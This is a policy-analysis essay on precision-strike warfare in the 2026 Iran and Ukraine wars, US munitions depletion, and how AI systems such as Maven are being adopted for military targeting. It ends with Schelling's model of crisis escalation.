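The United States struck Iran more than 13,000 times in the 39 days before the first ceasefire. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son succeeded him. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, but after a week it was launching 90 percent fewer missiles and 83 percent fewer drones. If CSIS measured the fall from the average of those four days, Iran went from about 125 missiles and 500 drones a day to about 12 and 85.

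Some weapons still got through, including a missile that killed nine people in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh on 1 March. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports casualties and extensive damage at bases, though not enough to reduce American and allied operations. Iran's launches fell even though it still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to the head of US defence intelligence, quoted in Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles*. Either Iran was saving them or American strikes had made them hard to launch, and the published figures do not show which.

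### How quickly the weapons ran down

The defenders used many interceptors to achieve this success. The United States fired 198 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude, in the first 16 days. Cronkite News (2026) puts that at roughly 40 percent of the stock and $3 billion. Lockheed Martin could make about 96 a year, so replacing them would take about two years of production.

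The size of these stocks is secret, so CSIS estimated it from budget documents. The table gives CSIS's estimates of the share of each stock that US forces used in the 39 days. The Tomahawk figure is from TWZ's *Severity of America's depleted advanced weapons stockpiles detailed in new report* (2026), and the others are from The News' *Iran conflict leaves US missile stockpiles heavily depleted*.

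| Weapon | Purpose | Share of US stock used |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD | Stops ballistic missiles at high altitude | More than half |
| Patriot | Stops missiles and aircraft at shorter range | Almost half |
| Precision Strike Missile | Hits ground targets from a land launcher | Over 45% |
| Tomahawk | Hits ground targets from ships and submarines | About a third |
| SM-3 | Stops ballistic missiles from ships | Over 30% |
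| JASSM | Hits ground targets from aircraft at long range | More than 20% |
| SM-6 | Stops aircraft and missiles from ships | At least 10% |

The United States will need years to replace the missiles it used in the Iran war. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, nearly twelve times the 86 that the Pentagon had bought in an average year. Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* reports that THAAD stocks should recover in 2029 and Tomahawk stocks in 2030 or 2031. Small Wars Journal reports that US forces used 1,060 to 1,430 of 2,330 Patriots. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 Patriots a year and roughly half go to allies, so replacing those used would take three and a half to nearly five years without the planned increase in output.

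The ceasefire collapsed in July, and renewed fighting has cut stocks further. Park estimates that fewer than 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAAD interceptors remain, and warns that commanders may have to take more risks. They could, for example, fire fewer interceptors at each missile. Suppose the defenders have 250 interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time, and 250 missiles arrive over several weeks. Firing two at each missile stops, on average, 120 of the first 125 but uses up the stock, so the other 125 also get through, for a total of 130. Firing one at each lets only 50 through. But if the attacker has just 100 missiles, firing two at each lets 4 through and firing one lets 20 through. The better choice therefore depends on how many missiles the enemy has left, which makes intelligence about that number almost as valuable as more interceptors.

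CSIS nevertheless judged that the United States had enough weapons for any plausible course of this war, because it could switch to cheaper ones. A JASSM missile costs $2.6 million, while a bomb with a guidance kit delivers the same 1,000-pound payload for less than $100,000. An aircraft has to fly much closer to its target to drop the bomb, which American aircraft could do because they had destroyed Iran's air defences. Two equal powers could not do this while both sides' air defences survived. There is also no good, cheap way to defend against ballistic missiles. The Iran war therefore probably understates how fast two equal powers would use up their best weapons.

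### What a war with China would need

CSBA's *Beyond Precision* (2023) had already estimated how many weapons five campaigns against China would require. It listed the targets for each campaign, counted the points that weapons would have to hit, and calculated how many weapons would give at least a 90 percent chance of success at each point. It assumed that Chinese defences would intercept 10, 25 or 50 percent of the weapons.

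| Campaign | Weapons needed for all targets |
|---|---|
| Stop an invasion force in the Taiwan Strait | 600 to 2,400 anti-ship, and 1,000 to 4,200 against aircraft |
| Disable outposts in the South China Sea | 500 to 2,100 |
| Disrupt headquarters, sensors and communications | 2,800 to 10,700 |
| Attack bases in eastern and southern China | 5,700 to 23,000 |
| Attack arms factories and fuel supplies | 6,400 to 26,000 |

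The high figures are about four times the low ones because an attacker needs more weapons when defences stop a larger share of them. If defences stop a fraction *q* of weapons and every weapon that arrives succeeds, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − *q*ⁿ. For at least a 90 percent chance of success, an attacker needs one weapon when *q* is 10 percent, two when it is 25 percent and four when it is 50 percent. An improvement in guidance or planning that cut interceptions from 50 to 25 percent would therefore be worth as much as doubling the stockpile.

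At the price CSBA used for a JASSM, about $1.25 million, 23,000 of them would cost nearly $29 billion, or about five years of American spending on precision munitions at the 2023 level. That would pay only for the first strikes, and more would be needed if China repaired its airfields. A real campaign would also use cheaper weapons, and CSBA left out what allies could contribute. Even so, it concluded that the United States would probably struggle to keep enough precision weapons for a comprehensive campaign against a great power, even with more spending. Karako expects American forces to run out of some key munitions within the first week of a war in the region.

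CSBA counted only American needs. The same calculation would apply to Chinese attacks on defended American and allied bases, though China would be fighting much closer to home.

### Why the wars have not ended

Maurer argues that wars in a mature regime may drag on because each side destroys the other's attacking forces, and because superpowers will hold back some of their strength as they try to coerce each other without provoking nuclear war.

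The war in Ukraine fits this pattern fairly well. Ukraine drove the Black Sea Fleet away from much of the coast, and either army takes heavy losses if it gathers tanks in the kill zone for a breakthrough. Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that by 2026 Russian troops were gaining less ground per day than British soldiers had at the Somme in 1916. Russia's nuclear weapons have also discouraged Western governments from sending troops to fight.

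The war with Iran has also become a stalemate, but for a different reason. The United States and Israel have killed Iran's leader and badly damaged its forces, but Iran has kept its government, many of its missiles and its hold over shipping. It has done so without nuclear weapons and without destroying America's ability to project power. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Iran's nuclear programme was still unresolved after six months. Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes, Iran hasn't lost* (2026) judged that sanctions had battered Tehran without breaking it. By mid-November, an American naval blockade and Iran's refusal to give way had frozen talks, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026).

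Arquilla offers an older explanation, that bombing a country seldom makes its government give in. American bombing flattened North Korean cities in a war that ended in a draw, and the United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than the Allies had on Nazi Germany, yet lost. Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999, after 78 days of bombing, is a partial exception. This pattern predates precision-strike complexes, so the Iranian stalemate is weak evidence for Maurer's theory.

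The same war also shows the limits of better scouting. In the opening weeks, American forces found and hit around 500 targets a day, with AI helping to select them, while Iran could do nothing similar. This advantage let them wear down Iran's defences and cut its launches, but it did not win the war. Forces can also locate a building correctly without knowing what it is. On the first day, a strike on an Iranian school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. Arquilla attributes the strike to data that predated the school's opening and that nobody checked against recent satellite images.

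### Biddle's objection

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, doubts that precision weapons and drones have transformed war. He argues in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) that sometimes-new tools have produced mostly familiar results because armies adapt. The war in Ukraine looked to him more like the Western Front in 1917 than a high-tech revolution, with its trenches, minefields and millions of unguided shells.

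Biddle points out that armies lost tanks at least as fast in some earlier wars as in Ukraine. Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and hardly anyone thought the tank was obsolete. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting tanks in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, which was possible because factories kept supplying new ones. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their starting tanks in the first year and a half of their war, and many observers concluded that the tank was finished.

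Biddle makes a similar comparison for artillery. Assuming that shells caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, he calculates that Ukrainian guns, with drones to find targets, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees this as steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year rather than a leap. His estimate relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties, and if Ukraine exaggerated that count, the true figure would be closer to those of the world wars.

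Armies limit the damage by using what Biddle calls the "modern system", which combines cover, concealment, dispersal, suppressing fire, small units that move independently, and close cooperation between different types of forces. Dispersal alone can offset a large technical gain. A shell that kills everyone within 50 metres covers about 0.8 hectares. It will kill an average of 0.8 soldiers if 100 are spread evenly over a square kilometre, but only 0.08 if 10 are, so the attacker would need ten shells to do the same harm.

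Biddle's view also explains why similar weapons have produced different results. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook most of the region within weeks. In the summer of 2023 it had more Western equipment but made little progress against deep defences and minefields in the south. The depth and preparation of the Russian defences differed much more between the two offensives than the technology did.

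Some later writers agree with him. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that drones mainly substitute for capabilities the two armies lack and have produced stalemate instead of decisive movement. If so, an army with strong air power and plenty of shells might fight quite differently. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz 2025) raises the possibility that such a force could break through before enemy drones had much effect.

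### The reply

Since Biddle wrote, drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties. Artillery caused most casualties in 2023, but ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* later put the share caused by drones at 80 percent. A steady trend in casualties per hundred shells is therefore weak evidence about the war as a whole.

Dispersal also works less well against drones than against shells. Spreading out reduces the harm from a shell because fewer soldiers are near the explosion, but a drone that targets one person does the same harm however far away the others are. Dispersal still makes soldiers harder to find.

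Others see changes in how armies fight and organise. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) describes the work of the Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov, who regards drones as the tip of a communications system that can send live video to many users at once. Meduza concludes that drones have changed tactics, the conduct of campaigns and even strategy. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that the debate over whether drones favour attack or defence misses this larger shift.

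The comparison with 1917 is also compatible with a revolution in military affairs. One was under way during that stalemate, as armies developed the tanks and new infantry tactics that would dominate the next world war. Someone who judged only by the position of the front would have missed it. Friedman takes a middle position, that new methods add to older ones without replacing them. He credits Krepinevich's 1992 assessment with foreseeing the spread of drones and precision weapons and the contest between hiders and finders, but he does not endorse its more revolutionary promises, such as an end to the fog of war.

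Biddle's specific figures are now out of date, but his main argument has held up better. Drones have made the front deadlier and changed who does the killing, but neither army has been able to use them to win quickly. Whether drones have revolutionised warfare is still unsettled. The Hoover analysis suggests that layered air defences and better-protected vehicles might let armoured forces cross the kill zone again, and Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant as countermeasures improve. A successful armoured offensive against an enemy with plenty of drones would strongly support Biddle, while repeated failures by skilled and well-equipped armies would strengthen the case for a real revolution.

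### What carries over to AI

Both wars support a limited inference about AI. A side can win most exchanges of fire and still fail to get what it wanted from the war, because the enemy can absorb losses and refuse to give in. This reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of weapon used, so a country with better AI might win most cyber operations or find most targets without forcing its rival to accept terms.

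The evidence about exhausted stocks applies less directly to AI. A missile stock limits how much a country can fire in total, while chips can be reused and so limit only how much AI it can use at any moment. Some AI-assisted weapons do run out, however. An attack that relies on a secret software flaw may stop working once the defender has seen it and repaired the flaw, so a country could use up its best ways into enemy networks in the first days of a war, much as the United States used up its interceptors.

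AI is largely a commercial technology, so drones may be a better guide to it than long-range missiles. Wirtz recalls that in 1996 the strategist Colin Gray expected the new way of war to spread quickly because it used commercial technology. Watts found that long-range battle networks spread slowly. But both armies in Ukraine built huge drone forces within a few years, partly from Chinese commercial parts.

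Gray also warned against dubious historical analogies, and this one lacks its central case because no two great powers with complete battle networks have fought each other. Nobody has therefore observed the mature regime in a form comparable to a rivalry between the United States and China. If Biddle is right, two countries with equally good AI could get very different results depending on how well their forces use it. If his critics are right, the technology itself may force both sides to change, and the slower one could suffer badly before it catches up.

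## Adoption as the remaining source of advantage

Writers on military revolutions have long claimed that once both sides have a new technology, the side that reorganises around it wins. Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the Pentagon's 1992 assessment of precision strike, held this view. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) quotes a memorandum in which Marshall accepted that technology makes a revolution possible but wrote that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop", meaning plans for how forces will use their equipment to achieve an aim. He added that in many cases a revolution also requires new military organisations.

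If this is true of AI, a country with slightly worse models could still gain an advantage over a rival that has the best models but wastes them.

### How two navies used the same ships

Krepinevich treated the aircraft carrier as a technology that the United States and Japan both mastered, so neither dominated. Daniels, by contrast, argues that both navies had advanced carriers and aircraft, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage by finding better ways to organise and use them.

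The American work began in the 1920s, when war games at the Naval War College suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. On the *Langley*, the first American carrier, crews had been lowering each aircraft into the hangar before the next one landed. Captain Joseph Reeves had them park the aircraft behind a barrier at the front of the deck instead, so that others could land in quick succession. Within a few years the *Langley* went from carrying about 14 aircraft to 42, and the only new equipment was simple.

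Japan was also ahead in how it organized its carriers. In April 1941 it grouped its large carriers into a single striking force, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The US Navy was still sending its carriers out mostly one at a time, each with its own escorts. That winter, Japan appeared to have adopted the carrier better than the United States had.

The Americans then overtook Japan. They sent experienced pilots home to train new ones, while Japan kept most of its best pilots in combat until they died. The Americans also fitted their ships with combat information centres, where teams collected radar reports and directed fighters towards incoming aircraft. At the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan lost three carriers and most of its carrier aircraft.

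But the United States had 15 carriers in that battle and Japan had nine, and American submarines sank two of the three that Japan lost. The Americans had also learned from codebreaking where to wait for the Japanese fleet at Midway in 1942. Organisation was therefore only one of several American advantages, and "decisive" is too strong. The case does show that a lead in adoption can change hands within two or three years, because navies at war learn quickly.

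### Daniels's four-part test

Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a revolution in military affairs into four parts and looks for progress in each. The table compares his 2022 assessment of AI with the carrier case.

| Part of the test | Aircraft carriers | AI in 2022, according to Daniels |
|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Aircraft that could carry bombs and torpedoes from a ship | Fast but uneven, and unreliable outside the conditions of training |
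| Evolution of military systems | Carriers with their own squadrons | Many applications, most of them immature |
| Operational innovation | Massed air strikes from beyond the range of guns | Very little |
| Organisational adaptation | Fleets built around carriers instead of battleships | None in the United States or China |

He concluded that over the next decade or so AI might improve reconnaissance-strike systems without replacing the existing way of fighting. The main American programme aimed to connect "sensors to shooters", which had been a goal since the Gulf War.

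The test has no thresholds, so two analysts could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether an armed force had passed. It also works better in hindsight. The *Langley* entered service twenty years before the carrier battles of 1942, and for most of that time the battleship still seemed to be the centre of the fleet. The test is still useful because it keeps analysts from treating progress in one part as progress in all four. The technology has clearly advanced since 2022, so most of the doubt is now about the other three parts.

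### Maven in the Iran war

The best evidence on military systems comes from Maven, which began in 2017 as software for searching drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir has since developed from it. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit could best strike a target, from what direction and with which weapon. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's Claude. Commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

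Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the result "revolutionary", but it does not meet Daniels's definition, which requires a revolution to make the earlier way of fighting obsolete. Maven instead speeds up the sequence of finding, choosing, striking and assessing targets that Soviet theorists described in the 1980s. It is strong evidence that military systems have evolved, which is one part of the test, and on that part AI has moved well beyond where it stood in 2022.

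Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be true if a suggestion becomes a target only when an officer approves it.

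The war offers much less evidence of operational innovation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran had not given in. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that American leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The armed forces had used AI to do much more of what they already did, without a new plan for defeating Iran.

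### What went wrong at Minab

The mistaken strike on the Iranian school in Minab shows how incomplete the integration was. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site, which the military had listed as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded the changes in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

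Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Maven then recommended the site, and some personnel trusted its recommendations too much, according to people involved in the military's internal review. Their account comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

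Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* offers a competing account in which people alone are to blame. It argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November. The two accounts can be reconciled, though. Software that drew on the old database repeated an error that it might have caught with access to newer information. The outcome depended on which records the armed forces had connected to the system and what they had asked it to check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

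But better connections would not have been enough. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

Faster targeting also leaves less time to check each target unless the number of reviewers grows. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to check one target. A list of 1,000 then takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. If AI triples the list and the same staff must check it in one shift, each target gets ten minutes. Maven cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, so checking became the slow step, and a commander under pressure can easily shorten it.

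It is also disputed whether Maven has made targeting more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that it has. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that the software was at fault, since the number and type of strikes also changed. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor said the men inside were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error came at the next step, identification.

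Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now also uses AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This small organisational adaptation happened under the pressure of war, as did the changes in American carrier fleets after 1941.

### Pentagon plans and the companies' conditions

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, and the Pentagon later announced an initiative for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. These announcements show intent, but Daniels suggested looking instead for new doctrine that changes how forces train and for test methods that officers can depend on. Testing was one of the eight bottlenecks Steckler found in American adoption, so dependable test methods may be slow to appear.

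The American armed forces also depend on companies that may object to how the military uses AI. According to Klare, by May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. Manufacturers of guided bombs do not normally attach such conditions to a sale, but an AI developer can because it keeps updating the model and often runs it under its own terms.

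The dispute can support either view of where the advantage lies. If Maven works about as well with a different company's model, the model was replaceable, and the valuable part was the data, the software around it and the people who knew how to use them. If the change set Maven back by months, depending on one supplier was itself a failure of adoption.

### Chinese "intelligentization"

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call this process "intelligentization". It is the last of three stages of modernisation that Xi Jinping described in 2020. "Mechanization" supplies modern weapons, "informatization" connects them and collects their data, and "intelligentization" uses AI to manage the data and automate the weapons. The aim is a world-class military by the middle of the century.

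The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked publications, dating from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles focused mostly on "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Chinese officers want AI to combine information from different services, coordinate groups of machines, send data faster and speed up supply. These uses resemble Maven more than a new way of fighting, so by Daniels's test China too seems to be extending reconnaissance-strike.

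The Chinese writers list obstacles that American officers would recognise: too little data, inadequate algorithms and many commanders who do not understand AI well. Adoption could also create weaknesses, such as hidden backdoors in software or "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing commanders a narrow selection of information. The RAND researchers found little discussion of escalation or of AI that acts outside human control.

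The researchers acknowledge that journal articles may not reveal much about what units do. Officers also have reasons to praise a policy that Xi favours, so their complaints are more informative than their ambitions. The shortage of data is probably the hardest problem to fix. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has just recorded thousands of real strikes and their results. Watts gave a similar reason for the slow spread of battle networks, noting that most countries had no recent wars to learn from.

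Horowitz nevertheless worries that China could adopt AI faster. He told ChinaTalk that American companies might lead in breakthroughs while the US government lags because of its bureaucracy, its budget system and the relationship between the president and Congress. He doubts that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He also thinks no one yet knows whether military returns rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is.

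### Who adopts well

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. If both are high, as with aircraft carriers, few countries adopt the innovation and the early leaders keep their advantage for longer. If it is expensive but fits existing habits, rich countries gain. If it is cheap but disruptive, newer and more flexible organisations can overtake established ones.

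He judges an organisation's ability to change by how much it spends on experiments, how old it is, and how broadly it defines its main task. Old organisations accumulate rules and people who benefit from those rules. His most striking example is suicide bombing, which costs very little. Young armed groups readily adopted it, but older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

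The money needed to adopt AI depends on its use. Running thousands of copies of a frontier model takes a great deal, but attaching a small model to a drone does not. The theory therefore predicts that the United States and China will dominate the first use, and that smaller or newer forces can excel at the second. Ukraine, which made drones a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, fits this prediction. But Russia set up a similar branch the following year, which shows that rivals can copy at least the formal structure of an organisation, as well as a weapon.

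The theory does not clearly favour either superpower, because both have huge, old armed forces with strong internal interests and both spend heavily on experiments. It more usefully predicts that each will struggle wherever AI threatens the jobs, budgets or authority of the people who have to approve it.

### Headquarters, units and judgement

AI might change who gives orders, but Burdette and colleagues at RAND do not expect it to concentrate all control in headquarters or to make headquarters almost unnecessary, because headquarters and units each know things the other does not. Headquarters could direct every vehicle itself if it could see everything and think instantly, and it might hardly be needed if every vehicle carried a capable AI.

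Suppose a drone unit has orders to destroy a bridge. Its crews can see that the enemy has just abandoned the far bank, but jamming may stop them from reporting it. Headquarters knows that friendly troops plan to cross the bridge tomorrow, but may not want to send that plan to drones the enemy could capture. Making either end more intelligent would not give it the fact it lacks. Armed forces will therefore have to keep dividing authority, though AI may change which decisions belong where. The RAND analysts think the side that manages the transition best may win. This is a judgement about a future war, but it agrees with what happened to the carrier fleets.

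*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, reaches a related conclusion. It argues that as AI makes predictions easier to produce, the data and judgement used with them become more valuable, just as a fall in the price of coffee raises demand for milk. Judgement here means deciding what to aim for and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

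A strike is worthwhile only if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the target is military, *V* is the value of hitting it if it is, and *C* is the harm done if it is not. This means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *V*). The threshold is 90 percent if a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, and 99 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Suppose Maven lists 1,000 sites, each with a 95 percent chance of being military. A commander with the 90 percent threshold would strike them all and hit about 50 civilian sites, while one with the 99 percent threshold would strike none without further checks. Both have the same AI, and neither could use a better model to determine which threshold is right.

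Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do best where data are plentiful and people agree on the aim, as in supply and administration, and worst in command and strategy. For routine targets, a government might be able to reduce the need for human judgement by setting a threshold for strikes once and letting software apply it. But the harm from a mistake depends on circumstances, such as whether peace talks are under way, and somebody has to notice when those circumstances change. The age of their argument is a more serious problem. They wrote when most AI made predictions, but current agents also plan and carry out work, including some of the work of fitting AI into an organisation.

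### Whether AI agents could do the adopting

These arguments all assume that adoption is slow because people have to do it. Capable agents might connect old databases, write the missing software, test it and train the staff. An agent that linked the analyst's 2019 note to the target database would have fixed the fault behind the Minab strike. If agents can do this work quickly, two rivals with similar models should soon be equally good at using them, and adoption would no longer give either one a lasting advantage.

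OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, includes figures that help to test this. It estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone. Even so, the rate at least doubled in seven months, which is very fast compared with the replacement of a military database that is running years late.

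The rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their output to users. The second task is closer to the work an armed force does when it fits a model into its own systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

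If agents finish a share *s* of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, people can finish the whole job 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. For these rates, that is 4.8 times as fast at 79 percent, 1.9 times at 46 percent and only 1.3 times at 25 percent. Time spent checking the agents' work reduces all three speedups.

Software is also only part of adoption. Suppose a five-year programme has two years of programming and three of testing, training, and deciding who may do what. At a success rate of 25 percent, agents shorten the programming to a year and a half and the programme to four and a half years. Even if they did all the programming instantly, the programme would still take three years. Agents may shorten some of the other work too, for instance by running simulated tests or drafting manuals. They cannot make a service give up control of its data, or make commanders act on warnings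 like those that officers ignored before Minab.

OpenAI's staff are evidence that access to good agents does not make everyone equally good at using them. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some of that difference must come from the kind of work they do, and heavy use is not always effective use. But the gap exists even though they all work for one young company, have the same tools, and face few of the restrictions that armed forces place on secret data.

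The objection is therefore strongest for the technical part of adoption, and it will become stronger if agents improve at integration work as quickly as they have at research tasks. In the meantime, agents may widen the differences between armed forces, because a force that has already connected its records and decided who may act on them can give agents much more of the remaining work than one that has not.

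## When both sides automate decisions in a crisis

Speed usually helps an armed force that is already at war. In a crisis, when neither government has decided to fight, speed can leave both worse off, because each may attack only out of fear that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear in the early years of the nuclear missile, and his reasoning applies to any weapon that gives an advantage to whoever uses it first.

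### Schelling's model of mutual fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

In a simple model, a government that strikes first suffers a loss *C*, mainly from retaliation it could not prevent. If it waits and the other side strikes, it suffers a larger loss *D*. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. When it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pD*, so striking first has the lower expected loss once *p* is above *C*/*D*. With *C* at 30 and *D* at 100, the threshold is 30 percent, so a government that wants peace and thinks it more likely than war could still attack.

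Suppose two such governments know each other's numbers, and each sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack by accident or irrationally. Both wait, and because each knows the other will wait, their estimates stay at 5 percent. But with the same potential losses, both would strike if each expected the other to attack, and both expectations would prove correct.

Real governments don't know each other's thresholds, so fear can build up gradually. Suppose each government raises its own estimate by *m* percentage points for every point of fear it attributes to the other. An initial 5 percent then grows to 5 + 5*m* + 5*m*² and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *m*). That is 10 percent if *m* is 0.5, 25 percent if it is 0.8 and 50 percent if it is 0.9. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect. If the threshold is 30 percent, two governments with an *m* of 0.9 go to war, while two with an *m*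 of 0.8 stay at peace, even though both pairs started at 5 percent.

### What accuracy, warning and haste change

| Change | Cost of striking first (*C*) | Cost of waiting if the enemy strikes (*D*) | Estimated chance of attack (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate weapons on both sides | Falls, because fewer enemy weapons survive to retaliate | Rises, because the enemy's strike does more damage | Rises, because the enemy has the same temptation |
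| Automated warning | Rises if the enemy can react before the strike lands | Falls if forces can scatter in time | Moves with every reading, including false ones |
| Less time to decide | Falls if the enemy cannot react | Rises, because forces cannot scatter | Harder to correct after a false alarm |

If the damage to a country is proportional to the number of enemy weapons that reach it, *C*/*D* is the share of the enemy's weapons that would survive a first strike. If better accuracy cuts this share from 50 to 10 percent, the threshold also falls to 10 percent. In the earlier example of equal fleets, whichever side fired first lost nothing, so *C* was zero and any fear at all was a reason to fire. Beliefs can have the same effect as real capabilities, and an earlier RAND analysis pointed out that the perceived potential of AI matters to deterrence whether or not the capability exists.

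Warning systems affect *p*. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the book that reprints the 1958 paper, Schelling noted that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other.

An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis than on a quiet day. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it only to about 1 percent. In a crisis, when leaders already put the chance at 5 percent, the same alarm raises it to 84 percent. If a second, independent system of the same quality then detects nothing, the estimate falls back to 5 percent. If the threshold for striking is 30 percent, leaders who have time to consult the second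 system will wait, and those who don't may strike.

Something like this happened in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have used far more missiles, and ground radar later detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

### Where conventional war touches nuclear war

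In a precision-strike regime, many valuable forces are deadly but easy to hit. An enemy can destroy aircraft at a known base, or a launcher that has left its tunnel, within the first hour of a war. The owner of such forces therefore has a reason to use them early, as the Russian theorists Krepinevich summarised expected.

The danger is greater if nuclear forces are among the targets. Watts and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have pointed out that accurate conventional weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. A conventional missile that can hit a launcher can destroy a nuclear weapon without a nuclear explosion. A government losing its nuclear forces this way may consider using them while it still can, even though the enemy has not used nuclear weapons.

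A country under attack may be unable to tell what the enemy is trying to do. China has built both nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-21 missile. An attacker hunting the version that threatens aircraft carriers could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and Chinese leaders would have no quick way to know it was a mistake. Radars, satellites and headquarters can also serve both kinds of force, so an attempt to blind an enemy's conventional missiles may look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

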